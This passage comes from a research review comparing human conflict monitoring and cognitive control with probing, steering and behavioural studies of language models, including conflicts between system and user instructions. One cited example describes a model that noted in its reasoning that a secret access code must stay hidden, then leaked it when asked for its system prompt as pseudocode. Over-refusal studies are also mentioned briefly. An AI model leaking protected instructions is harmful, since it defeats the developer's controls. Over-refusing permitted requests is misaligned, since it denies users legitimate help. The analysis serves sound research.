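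A probe may also detect something other than competition. In *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise, token by token, when a model's reasoning about an image relied on contradictory information. The probes scored between 0.93 and 0.99 out of 1. But a language model produced the labels by annotating the written reasoning, so the probes may only detect that the model is writing about a contradiction. Contradictory inputs affected the reasoning in 78% to 90% of cases, depending on the model, so a contradictory prompt does not guarantee response conflict.

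### When models comment on a conflict

A model can mention a conflict without resolving it well. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Resolving*, gave models a growing set of documents on topics such as health and finance, some of them misleading, and asked them to reconcile the documents and then recommend an action. Of the four main models, Qwen2.5-7B acknowledged contradictions most often (51%) and also gave the most dangerous recommendations (67%). Mistral-7B had the lowest rates of both (12% and 18%). These rates are unreliable because the automated judge agreed poorly with people (kappa 0.12) and the study counted acknowledgements by searching for words such as "however". A smaller check with human ratings supported the main finding that acknowledging a contradiction did not make a safe recommendation more likely.

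Whether a model reports a conflict also depends on the task it is given. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) gave six models tax cases with contradictory facts. The strongest models reported the contradiction when asked to check the cases, but when asked to calculate the tax in the same cases, they gave the answer they would have given without it.

*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) found a similar gap in Gemma-4-31B. The system prompt, which an application's developer writes and which should take priority over the user's messages, required answers in English, but the user's last message asked for French. The model followed the system prompt 61.7% of the time when one unrelated exchange separated the two instructions, and never when eight did. Yet when asked in a separate prompt whether the instructions conflicted, the model almost always answered correctly.

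These results show that models can detect a conflict when asked to look for one. The question itself prompts the model to compare the two instructions, so the model may not detect the conflict when its task is to calculate tax or answer in French.

Some models identify the conflict during the task and still fail. In one of Kariyappa and Suh's examples, the system prompt forbade the model to reveal an access code, and the user asked for the system prompt as pseudocode. In its written reasoning, the model noted that the code must not appear, but it then included the code in the pseudocode it gave the user.

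### Scoring the conflict between two answers

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) measured conflict while models worked on a question. They were testing one proposed indicator of consciousness in AI, but they present the results as findings about information processing, not experience.

In a typical prompt, the researchers tell the model that the capital of France is New York, then ask it for the capital of France. The model reasons in writing before giving a final answer. The researchers call its internal representations of "Paris" and "New York" *beliefs*, meaning representations that guide the response, whether or not the model treats them as true.

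To see whether an activation encodes Paris, they copy it into a separate run of the model on the prompt "Sure, I'll tell you about x", in place of the "x". If the model then writes about Paris, the activation counts as encoding Paris. The share of layers that pass this test at position $i$ in the reasoning is the belief's dominance there, $\phi_i$. The conflict between Paris ($P$) and New York ($N$) at that position is

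$$c_i = \phi_i(P)\,\phi_i(N)\,\bigl(1 - |\phi_i(P) - \phi_i(N)|\bigr)$$

and the conflict score for the whole answer is the average over all positions.

The product resembles Hopfield energy, but the last factor lowers the score when one belief is much more dominant than the other, which partly fixes the problem Nozari raised. Dominances of 0.3 and 0.3 give 0.09, while 0.9 and 0.1 now give only 0.018. Some trade-off remains, since 0.9 and 0.27 also score about 0.09.

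Each prompt also instructed the model either to treat the user's input as authoritative or to trust its own knowledge when the two conflicted. For each instruction, the researchers ran 300 questions on Llama-3.3-70B and compared the 100 answers with the lowest conflict scores to the 100 with the highest. The table shows how often the model adopted the user's false claim.

| Instruction | Low conflict | High conflict |
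|---|---|---|
| Prioritise the user | 39% | 53% |
| Prioritise the model's own knowledge | 11% | 7% |

In both rows, the model followed the instruction more often when conflict was high. The difference between the two trends was statistically significant (p = 0.039), and it was larger among questions that fell into the same conflict group under both instructions (p = 0.003). Qwen3-4B showed the same pattern, with adoption of the user's claim rising from 28% to 41% under the first instruction and falling from 35% to 30% under the second. The comparison was not possible for Gemma-3-27B because it always adopted the user's claim when told to prioritise the user.

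Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues suggest that models may track internal conflict and use it to regulate their behaviour. The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The fall from 11% to 7% is four answers in a hundred and could easily be due to chance, so their case depends largely on the rise in the first row.

That rise also has a simpler explanation. Llama tends to favour Paris even after the prompt asserts New York, so in many low-conflict cases New York was probably barely active and the model gave the true answer, Paris. A high conflict score requires New York to be active too, which makes the model more likely to answer New York whether or not anything detects the conflict.

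The fall under the other instruction could have a similar cause. The researchers found that models usually gave the user's answer only when the true one was almost absent from their activations. The conflict score is low by definition in those cases, so most of these answers are in the low-conflict group. A better test would control for the strength of each belief and measure whether the conflict score still predicts how often the model follows the instruction.

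### Raising conflict directly

The researchers also tried to raise conflict themselves. They took questions that Llama had originally answered correctly ("Paris") and split them by instruction. In one group, the model was instructed to prioritise the user, so its original answer went against the instruction. In the other, it was instructed to trust its own knowledge, so its original answer already complied.

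For each question, the researchers found the point in the original reasoning where both beliefs were most strongly encoded together, and added the corresponding activations at every position up to the final answer. They changed only the activations and kept the written reasoning the same. If the model uses conflict as a signal to consult the instruction, more answers should change in the group where the instruction favours New York.

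The answer flipped in 10.3% of cases when the instruction favoured the new answer and in 1.4% when the instruction opposed it. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues argue that steering alone cannot explain the difference, because they applied the same intervention to both groups.

However, the same intervention can have different effects on answers that start at different distances from a tie. Suppose the log-odds in favour of Paris are 1 for every answer in the first group and 4 for every answer in the second. An intervention that shifts them by 2 towards New York would flip every answer in the first group and none in the second, even without any monitoring by the model. Llama's margins probably differed in the same direction. Across all its answers, the median dominance of Paris over New York was 0.12 when the instruction favoured the user and 0.26 when it favoured the model's knowledge. The gap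 may be smaller among the answers that were originally "Paris", but the researchers do not report matching the groups by margin.

General disruption could also flip answers that were already close. In a different steering test, a representation of the competing answer flipped 28% of answers, compared with 6.5% for an unrelated representation and 4.6% for random noise, so the content of the representation mattered in that test. Running the same controls on the two instruction groups, after matching the groups on their starting margins, would show whether higher conflict is needed to produce the difference.

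### Reports about internal states

The same study tested whether models can report how strongly they represent an answer. Each prompt contained 30 questions labelled 1, 2 or 3 according to the measured dominance of one answer. The model had to label a new question without being told what the labels meant. Llama's accuracy was 54% for the false answer and 46% for the true one, and Gemma's was 42% and 48%, compared with 33% by chance.

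Injecting a representation of the false answer into Gemma, with the text unchanged, raised the share of "high" labels for that answer from 17% to 47%. Across both models, injecting the relevant representation shifted the labels by 0.52 on average, compared with 0.09 for an unrelated one. The labels therefore depend on the activations and not only on the wording of the question.

This need not involve the model monitoring its own state. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues acknowledge that later layers could extract the label from the injected content through ordinary processing. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about similar experiments, whose results require only that an injected representation persists and influences the answer. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) sets a higher standard, counting a report as introspective only if it is accurate,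 depends causally on the internal state, does not rely on the model's earlier output, and comes from a representation of the state itself.

Conflict monitoring is less demanding in one respect, because the model would not have to report anything. A single number that responded to competition and increased control would be enough. But the labelling task concerns the strength of one belief at a time, so even perfect accuracy would not show that a model registers a conflict between two beliefs.

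### Choosing between the system and the user

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, wrote 41 pairs of incompatible requirements, such as answering in JSON and answering in plain English. They put one requirement in the system prompt and the other in the user's message, and a program checked which one the response met. All eight models followed each requirement at least 94% of the time when it appeared alone. When the requirements conflicted, the share of responses that followed the system prompt ranged across models from 10% (Llama-3.1-8B) to 96%.

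A model might follow a system instruction because it comes from the system or because it prefers that format anyway. To separate these explanations, the researchers also put both requirements in the user's message. The *system authority delta* is the share of responses that follow the system instruction minus the share that follow the same instruction when both requirements come from the user. A positive value means that placing an instruction in the system prompt gives it more weight.

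| Model | Responses that mention the conflict | System authority delta (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 34.3% | +2 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 15.2% | +19 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.3% | −26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.9% | −29 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 4.1% | +45 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 1.0% | −3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.4% | −15 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.3% | +20 |

Across all eight models, how often a model mentioned the conflict was nearly unrelated to how much extra weight it gave the system instruction, with a rank correlation of about −0.14. Gemma-3-27B mentioned the conflict in about a third of its responses but gave the system instruction almost no extra weight. Gemma-4-31B rarely mentioned it but gave the system instruction the most weight of any model, so models can evidently favour the system instruction without commenting on the conflict.

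The contrast between the two Gemma models is less informative than it looks because Gemma-3's chat format adds the system prompt to the user's message, leaving little to indicate which instruction had priority. Balp-Straffon and colleagues describe the model's choice as close to a coin flip even when it names the conflict, but a delta near zero shows only that the system prompt made no difference. The delta also combines responses that name the conflict with those that don't. Comparing these two groups within one model would show whether noticing the conflict goes with resolving it correctly.

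### Decoding the decision

Llama-3.1-8B nearly always sided with the user. A probe on the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model began to write, predicted which side would win with 97% accuracy, after adjustment for how often each side won. A classifier given only the prompt's requirements, their wording and which side each was on reached 80%. The activations therefore contained information about the outcome beyond these features of the prompt.

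The best probes for Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b reached 95% and 93%, but they read tokens that the models had already generated. The start of the response may show which side of the conflict the model followed, for instance if it opens with a JSON bracket.

These probes learned to predict which side wins, and none of them measures conflict. The winner is easiest to predict when one side is far ahead, which is when response conflict is low. A monitor in Botvinick and colleagues' sense would also have to respond to conflicts with different content. Probes trained on one category of requirement and tested on another averaged 50% accuracy in Qwen, which is chance, and 56% in gpt-oss. These results give little support for a general signal.

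Steering shows that some of this information can affect the outcome. On four of the conflicts, Llama-3.1-8B followed the system instruction in 13% of its coherent responses. The researchers trained a separate probe for each conflict and steered along the average of the four probe directions, which raised the rate to 53%. Steering along the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised it to only 16%. In terms of response competition, steering along a decision direction adds support to one response. This intervenes on control and does not require the model to detect a conflict first.

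*Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) had already probed the same Llama model, using conflicts between system and user instructions and conflicts between social cues, such as what a majority and a minority of professionals do. The probes predicted from an early stage which instruction the model would follow, with scores above 0.89. However, the directions for system conflicts and social conflicts were almost unrelated (cosine similarities between −0.02 and 0.03), which is further evidence against a single general signal, at least for the decision about which instruction to follow.

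Zeng also calculated how much the tokens of each instruction raised or lowered the score of the first word in the response. If one instruction raised it and the other lowered it, Zeng counted this as "conflict detection". This occurred in 25.61% of system conflicts and 16.42% of conflicts over social consensus. But these opposite effects show that the instructions compete, and a monitor would be an additional mechanism that responds to the competition. The measure also ignores the relative size of the two effects.

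In a small steering test, Zeng tried to make the model favour the system instruction. One instruction asked for at most five words and the other for at least thirty. Steering shortened the answers whichever instruction came from the system. Zeng interprets this as stronger instruction following in general, but a tendency towards shorter answers would produce the same result.

### Signals that affect later behaviour

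Hu (2025), in *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, looked for internal features related to conflict in a 4-billion-parameter model. The model saw two coloured words and named both ink colours. One group of features in layers 24 and 25 was more active on an incongruent second word if the first had also been incongruent. Switching these features off raised the error rate on incongruent second words from 17.5% to 59.2% when the first word was congruent, and from 2.5% to 20.8% when it was incongruent. The error rate on congruent second words hardly changed.

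These features seem to help the model name colours despite a competing word, as a control component would. It is less clear whether they also detect conflict. The second word was incongruent in both of the conditions that Hu compared to find them, so they reflect what came before rather than the current level of competition. The small effect on congruent words does not rule out general damage, since the model can get those words right just by reading them. After the change, the model sometimes wrote "ink" repeatedly, which it had never done before. Coloured words with no competing colour name would be a better control condition.

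The clearest evidence that a model acts on an internal signal comes from work on confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions without letting them abstain, and measured confidence as the probability a model assigned to its chosen answer. They then repeated the questions with an option to abstain. GPT-4o abstained more often on questions where its earlier confidence had been low, and its chance of abstaining fell by about 12 percentage points for each 0.1 rise in confidence. Question difficulty added little to the prediction of abstention once the analysis included confidence.

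To test whether confidence causally affects abstention, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B along a direction that separated high-confidence from low-confidence answers. The model abstained 66.5% of the time when steered most strongly towards low confidence, and 7.0% when steered most strongly towards high confidence. They attribute 67% of the effect to changes in confidence and 26% to changes in how the model uses it. But their measure of confidence includes the probability of abstaining, which is nearly the outcome itself. They also derived the steering direction from questions chosen by how much more likely the best answer was than abstaining, so steering may have shifted the model directly between answering and abstaining.

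Even if confidence drives abstention, confidence differs from response conflict. A model can have low confidence because two answers are both strong or because no answer is, and the theory treats these cases differently. Abstaining also avoids the choice, whereas control in the theory strengthens the task response so that the model produces it.

### Connecting detection to control

Kariyappa and Suh added monitors outside the model to link detecting a conflict to acting on it. In one monitor, a second copy of the model reads the conversation and checks only whether the latest message conflicts with a higher-priority instruction. If it does, the system discards the draft answer, inserts a warning and starts again. In another, the model reviews its own draft and rewrites it if the draft breaks a higher-priority instruction. On tasks with conflicting rules about the form of the answer, the better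 monitor for each model reduced failures by 81% to 99% in Gemma-4-31B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3.

This monitoring loop works, in that detecting a conflict changes the response. The size of the improvement suggests that the models made little use of their ability to detect conflicts unprompted. Part of the gain may come from the warning itself, which reminds the model of the system instruction just before it answers. Inserting the same reminder into every conversation would show how much the detection adds.

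The strongest evidence from inside the models shows that competing answers can be active at the same time, and that a probe can sometimes predict which one the model will give before the response begins. There is much less evidence that a model detects this competition and responds with more control. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues' intervention tests this most directly, but it cannot yet rule out that the answers that flipped were simply closer to a tie. It also doesn't test whether a conflict on one item affects the next, which the long Stroop lists could in principle test.

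## Adjustment after conflict, and switching between tasks

Researchers most often cite two findings as evidence for conflict monitoring. People show less interference after an incongruent trial (the *congruency sequence effect*) and when most trials in a list are incongruent (the *proportion congruency effect*).

### A worked example of each effect

Suppose that after a congruent trial, people take 600 milliseconds on a congruent item and 700 on an incongruent one. After an incongruent trial, they take 610 and 670. Interference falls from 100 milliseconds to 60, so the sequence effect is 40 milliseconds. The calculation needs all four averages because people might respond faster after an incongruent trial whatever comes next.

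Botvinick and colleagues' control equation produces both effects. Take the values from the earlier example ($\lambda = 0.5$, $\alpha = 4$, $\beta = 1$), and let conflict be 0.5 on every incongruent trial and zero on every congruent one. Over a long list, control then averages

$$\bar{C} = \alpha \bar{E} + \beta$$

where $\bar{E}$ is the average conflict. If half the trials are incongruent, control averages 2. From that level, one congruent trial lowers it to 1.5 and one incongruent trial raises it to 2.5, which is the sequence effect. If only a quarter of the trials are incongruent, control averages 1.5, and if three quarters are, it averages 2.5, which is the proportion effect. If interference were 150 milliseconds divided by the level of control, it would be 100 milliseconds at 1.5 and 60 at 2.5. In the full model, higher control also reduces conflict on later trials, so the differences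 would be smaller.

### Learning as a rival explanation

Schmidt (2018), in *Evidence against conflict monitoring and adaptation*, argues that ordinary learning can explain both effects and that conflict monitoring may be an illusion.

Schmidt's main objection to the proportion effect is that changing the share of incongruent trials usually changes what each word predicts. In a mostly congruent list, "blue" might appear in blue ink 9 times out of 12, so a person who reads the word can prepare the right response. In a mostly incongruent list, "purple" might appear in green 9 times out of 12, so the word predicts "green". Someone who learns these pairings will speed up on congruent trials in the first list and on incongruent trials in the second, without monitoring anything. Schmidt cites a 2014 experiment by Hazeltine and Mordkoff that varied the frequency of each pairing partly independently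 of the proportion. People did better on frequent pairings, but the proportion itself made no further difference.

The sequence effect has a similar problem, because people respond much faster when an item repeats exactly, and an exact repeat always has the same congruency as the trial before it. Repetition therefore speeds up congruent items after congruent trials and incongruent items after incongruent trials, which is the same pattern that an adjustment of control would produce.

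People also learn the pace of a task. A mostly congruent list gets them used to responding quickly, which helps most on the easy congruent trials. Schmidt found a similar pattern in a task with letters that were easy or hard to see, which involved no conflict. In another experiment, he made people wait before responding on some trials so that both lists had the same pace, and the proportion effect disappeared.

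### Separating inducer from diagnostic items

Defenders of conflict monitoring have answered the objection about pairings with a design described in *Dissociating selectivity adjustments from temporal learning* (Sprengel, Tomat and colleagues, 2022). *Inducer* items make a list mostly congruent or mostly incongruent. *Diagnostic* items, which use different words and colours, are congruent equally often in both lists. If interference on the diagnostic items is still smaller in the mostly incongruent list, learned pairings for those items cannot be the cause. Schmidt accepts that several experiments have found this difference but attributes it to pace, which affects every item in a list.

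Sprengel and colleagues reply that his waiting experiment may have removed the reason for control, because people with plenty of time gain little from the effort of ignoring a word. They propose a test in which people switch between two contexts that swap the target and the distractor, such as naming colours in one and reading words in the other. They assume that settings from one context partly carry over to the other. If incongruent trials are common in both, extra attention to colour helps in the first context and hurts in the second, so adjustments of attention partly cancel out. Expectations about pace would instead reinforce each other. The two explanations therefore predict opposite changes in the proportion effect.

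Schmidt and Weissman tested the sequence effect by alternating between two sets of items, such as left and right arrows on odd trials and up and down arrows on even ones, so that nothing could repeat from one trial to the next. The effect remained strong in some tasks but was absent from their Stroop and flanker tasks, although other researchers have found small effects there. In some later experiments with this design, after an incongruent trial, people responded faster to incongruent items than to congruent ones. Ignoring a distractor can reduce interference to zero but cannot reverse it, so people may have been expecting another mismatch.

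Even a real adjustment may not involve sharper attention. King, Donkin and colleagues (2012), in *Model-Based Analysis of Context-Specific Cognitive Control*, analysed data from 87 people doing a flanker task in which conflict was common on one side of the screen and rare on the other. The best explanation for most of them was that they needed more evidence before responding when the type of trial was unusual for its location. Learning clearly accounts for a large part of the older results, but how much conflict monitoring adds is still unsettled.

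### Why a prompt makes the problem worse

The objection about pace matters less for a language model that answers in a single token, because there is no response time for it to learn. The objections about pairings and repetition matter more, because a prompt keeps every earlier trial and its answer word for word, while people's memories of earlier trials fade.

Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, found that models attend strongly to their own previous responses and treat them as examples to copy. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) found that a model's final answer was about equally similar to the response before it whether the earlier conversation was of high or low quality. So a previous trial can shape the next answer whether or not it caused any conflict. An incongruent trial is also a clearer example of the task than a congruent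 one.

A fair test of the sequence effect could work as follows:

1. Use four colours for the inducer items and four others for the diagnostic items, so that no word or answer carries over.
2. Make each colour in a set the correct answer equally often, and make half the diagnostic items congruent.
3. Put the same earlier trials in every prompt and change only their order. Fill in the correct answers, so that errors cannot accumulate.
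4. End the earlier trials with an incongruent inducer in every prompt. In one condition, choose an inducer on which the model was close to a tie before the answer was filled in. In the other, choose one on which it clearly favoured the correct colour.
5. Measure the log-probability margin on the diagnostic item that follows.

Both final inducers show equally clearly that the task is to name the ink, but only one involves much response conflict. Conflict monitoring predicts less interference after the high-conflict inducer. The proportion effect is harder to isolate, because a list with more incongruent trials necessarily contains more examples that show which task to perform. Researchers could keep the number of incongruent trials the same and vary how much conflict they cause.

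### The sequence effect in vision-language models

The most direct test so far is Hu's two-word Stroop task, run on 13 open vision-language models. The two words had no colour in common, either as a word or as ink, so exact repetition was impossible. Twelve of the 13 models assigned a higher log-probability to the correct colour of an incongruent second word when the first word was also incongruent. The exception was the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, which made no errors in any condition, so Hu suspects a ceiling effect.

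The result is consistent with conflict monitoring, but Hu bases it only on incongruent second words. Showing a sequence effect also requires a comparison with congruent second words, because a model might do better on any word that follows an incongruent one. Hu acknowledges that conflict may instead help a model understand the task, which is possible because the model's first answer is in the context when it names the second colour.

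The data for another test may already exist. Hou and colleagues ran their Stroop and flanker tasks with trial sequences taken from three human participants, but they report no analysis of how one trial affected the next. Such an analysis would be informative only if the models could see the earlier trials.

There seems to be no direct test of the proportion effect in language models. The nearest evidence is that Patel and colleagues' models did better on incongruent words when every word in the list was incongruent than when the list was mixed, but the two kinds of list also differed in how clearly they showed the task.

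### Strong memory and weak control

The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test measures how well people adjust to recent experience when a rule changes without warning. They sort cards by colour, shape or number, learn only whether each choice was right, and have to notice when the rule changes. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) gave a text version of the test to six instruction-tuned models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, along with a flanker task and several tests of working memory.

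| Test | Models | People (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat 50 digits | 99–100% | 0% |
| Repeat 15 digits backwards | 0–83% | 0% |
| Remember items while checking sums | 92–99% | 53% |
| Remember words while judging sentences | 66–98% | 48% |
| Compare a letter with the one three back | 67–85% | 75% |
| Flanker task, incongruent items | 40–60% | 93–96% |
| Card sorting | 12–52% | 77% |

The high memory scores are unsurprising, because a model can look back at the digits while a person has to remember them. Models do less well when they have to change the order of the digits. Hou and colleagues found that their models reversed lists of only three digits with 61% accuracy, compared with 96% for people.

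With instructions like those given to people, five of the six models scored between 30% and 32% on the card-sorting task. Choosing one of the three rules at random on every card would give about 33%, so these models may have learned almost nothing from the feedback. They followed the previous rule on no more than 10% of cards but made other errors on 39% to 81%. People made the two kinds of error about equally often (12% and 9%). The models' main problem was therefore failing to find the current rule or to keep using it, rather than being stuck on an old one.

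A prompt that explained the best strategy raised Llama-3.1-70B from 31% to 50%. A more salient task cue should have this effect, but the prompt may also have supplied a strategy the model had not inferred. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) found evidence that models can misunderstand the n-back task. One Qwen model could not give two correct answers in a row in ten attempts, even with short demonstrations and feedback. A low score on a control task can therefore result from misunderstanding the task.

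On the flanker task, the reasoning version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 91% on incongruent items, compared with 47% for the ordinary version, and the gap between congruent and incongruent items shrank from 47 points to 7. In a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the gap shrank from 28 points to 1. These results are strong evidence that written reasoning reduces interference, but the models wrote equally long reasoning for both kinds of item. If conflict had triggered the extra effort, the reasoning should have been longer for incongruent items.

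Reasoning did not help Llama with card sorting. Its reasoning version scored 14% to 30%, depending on the prompt, compared with 28% to 33% for the ordinary version. Qwen3-8B with reasoning reached 53% on its best prompt, compared with 39% for Qwen2-7B without it, but the models are from different generations, so reasoning may not explain the gain. The models often did not finish their reasoning within 30,000 tokens. In one case, Qwen3-8B wrote that its last choice had been correct and then raised the possibility that the rule had changed, although its instructions were to keep any rule that worked.

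Newer models do much better. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, mostly with reasoning switched on. For each rule, a model scored five divided by the number of cards it needed to get five in a row right. The best models matched or exceeded the human range on the text version, where people averaged roughly 0.8, though only 11 people took part. *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (2025) had already reported human-level card sorting. The weakness that de Langis and colleagues found therefore applies to older open models, not to language models in general.

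### Switching tasks in a conversation

In a task-switching experiment, a cue tells people which task to do, whereas in card sorting they have to discover that the rule has changed. For example, *Testing three models of cognitive stress effects* (2026) describes a test in which a triangle means "judge whether the digit is greater than five" and a circle means "judge whether it is odd or even". A *switch cost* is how much slower or less accurate people are when the task changes than when it repeats. *Gearshift Fellowship* (2025) reports a game in which switching slowed people by 525 milliseconds and lowered their accuracy by 14 percentage points. Some of their errors came from applying the old rule.

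One explanation is *task-set inertia*, in which the settings for the old task stay partly active and compete with the new ones. A conversation could have a similar effect on a language model, because the old task remains in the context.

In *LLM Task Interference*, Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024) gave four models a history of six correctly completed exercises, then a question from a different task. They compared accuracy with and without the history, whereas switch cost in humans is measured by comparing switching tasks with repeating one. Their figures for algebra questions also allow the second comparison. The table gives percentage changes in accuracy relative to no history.

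| Model | After algebra | After summarising | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +16.2 | −10.4 | 26.6 |
| GPT-4 | +0.3 | −7.6 | 7.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | −1.4 | −19.3 | 17.9 |
| Mistral-7B | +32.9 | −22.6 | 55.5 |

All four models did worse after a switch than after a repetition, although several figures have wide margins of error. In Mistral, more than half of the difference comes from the benefit of seeing algebra examples rather than from inertia. The history also mattered far less when the final task was to judge film reviews, where changes ranged from about −5% to +3%. These models are old, and the study does not report whether they performed the previous task by mistake, which would be the clearest sign of inertia.

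Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, tested newer models on an unannounced change in which tools worked. An agent scheduled appointments using three groups of equivalent tools, and only one group worked reliably at any time. Group A was reliable for the first 15 turns and group B for the next 25. In the third stage, B stayed reliable, A became reliable again, or C became reliable for the first time. The table gives the share of tool calls that went to the reliable group in that stage.

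| Model | B stays reliable | A again | C for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 86% | 53% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 70% | 74% | 23% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52% | 52% | 25% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 40% | 82% | 17% |

MiMo shows the clearest inertia. It used A more when A became reliable again than it used B when B had been reliable all along, so it had kept some preference for the first tools that worked. GPT-5.5's shares were instead low because it often called several groups in the same turn. This let it succeed without adjusting to a change, and it still completed 87% of its turns successfully after the change to C.

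Ye then told the agents to reuse the tool that had worked most recently and to switch after a failure. Ye scored them by multiplying the shares from successive stages, so a high score required using the reliable tools after every change. GPT-5.5 rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek from 0.38 to 0.74, while MiMo and Gemini hardly improved. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek adapted when given an explicit cue, so their earlier scores do not show that they were unable to switch. However, all these habits formed during the session, and a disposition stored in the weights might be harder to change.

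### Practice and the direction of interference

In MacLeod and Dunbar's shape-naming experiment, practice reversed which of two tasks interfered with the other. Cohen and colleagues reproduced the reversal in their network by adding a pathway for shapes and training it for longer.

A reversal of interference is better evidence than a reduction. Schmidt points out that practice shrinks almost any difference between fast and slow responses, because slow responses have more room to improve. This general improvement cannot explain why a task that was subject to interference starts to cause it.

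More recent simulations also link habits to frequency. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, trained two connected networks together and penalised one of them for complexity. On a Stroop task, the penalised network learned to read the word and ignored both the ink colour and the task cue, while the other network used the cue to override it. On a navigation task with two goals, switching off the network that used the cue made the agent always go to the goal that had been more common in training. Making colour naming the more common task should therefore reverse the Stroop habit.

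Some experiments on language models, including those on symbol tuning and on refusals with and without reasons, have changed training and then measured a conflict. They mainly compared kinds of training, whereas MacLeod and Dunbar varied the amount of training. Camassa and Shiller compared the same model after successive stages of post-training, but the training method also changed between stages.

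A closer equivalent would teach a vision-language model to use colour words as made-up names for shapes. Researchers could save copies of the model after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 training examples and test each copy on naming shapes shown in incongruent colours and on naming the colours of those shapes. The theory predicts that colour would interfere with shape naming at first, and that shape names would later interfere with colour naming. Further training can weaken a model's ability to follow instructions, so the experiment would need a comparison model with the same amount of training on unrelated material.

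## What the experiments share, and rival explanations of them

Counting training examples would measure how strong a disposition is without looking at which response wins a conflict. Most of the main experiments lack a separate measure of this kind:

| Study | Trained disposition | Task cue | Outcome measured | Separate measure of the disposition's strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | A word's usual associations | Definition | Log-probability margin | Yes, on a prompt without the definition |
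| Patel and colleagues | Reading a word | Instruction to name its colour | Accuracy | Only that models read words almost perfectly |
| Farajidizaji and Raina | Giving the usual answer | Instruction to give another | Share of usual answers | Only whether the model could give the usual answer |
| Camassa and Shiller | Continuing a pattern | Instruction | Share of answers that follow the instruction | No, though the pattern's length is known |
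| Maskey and colleagues | Refusing alarming requests | Task frame | Refusal rate | No |
| Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues | Stating a known fact | Instruction on whom to trust | Share of answers that adopt a false claim | In the activations, but during the same response |

In all six experiments, the prompt calls for one response and training favours another. The outcome measures differ too much to compare the size of the interference across experiments.

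### When "strong" only means that it won

A researcher might say that one model named the ink colour because the task cue was strong, and that another read the word because its reading habit was strong. Used this way, response competition predicts nothing, because it would have fitted the opposite results equally well.

The remedy is to measure each side alone and then predict what happens when they conflict. Wang measured prior associations separately, so the prediction could fail, and for antonyms it did. Prior strength was also only modestly related to interference overall. In the simplest analysis, its full range of more than 20 nats corresponds to about 1.7 nats of interference.

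The task cue also needs a separate measure. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) has a suitable design, although it sets two instructions against each other rather than an instruction against a disposition. Some of its system prompts contain two opposed personas in varying order, with neither marked as primary. Others contain only one persona or none, so a researcher can measure how far each persona shifts the model by itself and then predict the result when the two clash.

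### Which response is the habit

Even a good measure of strength does not determine which response counts as the habit in the theory. Maskey and colleagues treat over-refusal as an unwanted response, whereas Sun, Lu and colleagues treat refusal as control.

Psychologists often separate habit from control by adding a *load*, a second task that occupies attention, or by giving people time to deliberate. Load should weaken control more than habit, and deliberation should help control. The two views of refusal therefore make opposite predictions:

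| View of refusal | With added load | With added deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| A habit that the task must overcome | More refusals | Fewer refusals |
| Control over a habit of complying | Fewer refusals | More refusals |

Maskey and colleagues measured refusal only as an outcome and varied neither load nor deliberation, so their refusal rates fit both views.

Olmo 3's training history does not settle which response is the habit either. Safety examples were only a small share of its fine-tuning data, so complying is by far the more practised response overall. But refusing may be more practised for requests with alarming wording, so the habit could differ between prompts.

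It seems better to define control by the goal. If the model should translate the traveller's question but decline to help with a real poisoning, control favours a different response in each case. On this view, load should increase both over-refusals and failures to refuse, and deliberation should reduce both. Testing this requires legitimate and harmful requests in the same experiment, because a study with only one kind could not distinguish this view from the other two.

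It is also unclear what would count as load for a language model. Asking the model to keep a running count while it translates comes close, but this adds an instruction, and irrelevant instructions can reduce refusals on their own. Written reasoning is a clearer equivalent of deliberation. However, if developers have trained the model to consult a safety policy as it reasons, which they may do, more refusals after reasoning would reflect that training.

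The same ambiguity affects Camassa and Shiller's experiment, where the instruction and the pattern are both in the prompt. Reasoning made models follow the instruction more often, which fits the view that the pattern is the habit. But if reasoning had made them follow the pattern more often, a researcher could have argued that the pattern was the real task, since the user never objected to it. Results can only count against the theory if researchers decide which side is the habit before they see them.

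### Examples as evidence about the task

The Bayesian account treats the prompt as evidence about which task or character the text calls for, and a trained disposition as the model's prior. This explanation does not require a distinction between habit and control.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) worked this out mathematically in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They assume that a hidden concept shapes each training document. In a short biography, for example, a nationality tends to follow a name. A model trained to predict such documents learns to infer the concept. If a prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and ends with "Marie Curie was", the model infers the same concept from the examples and continues with "Polish".

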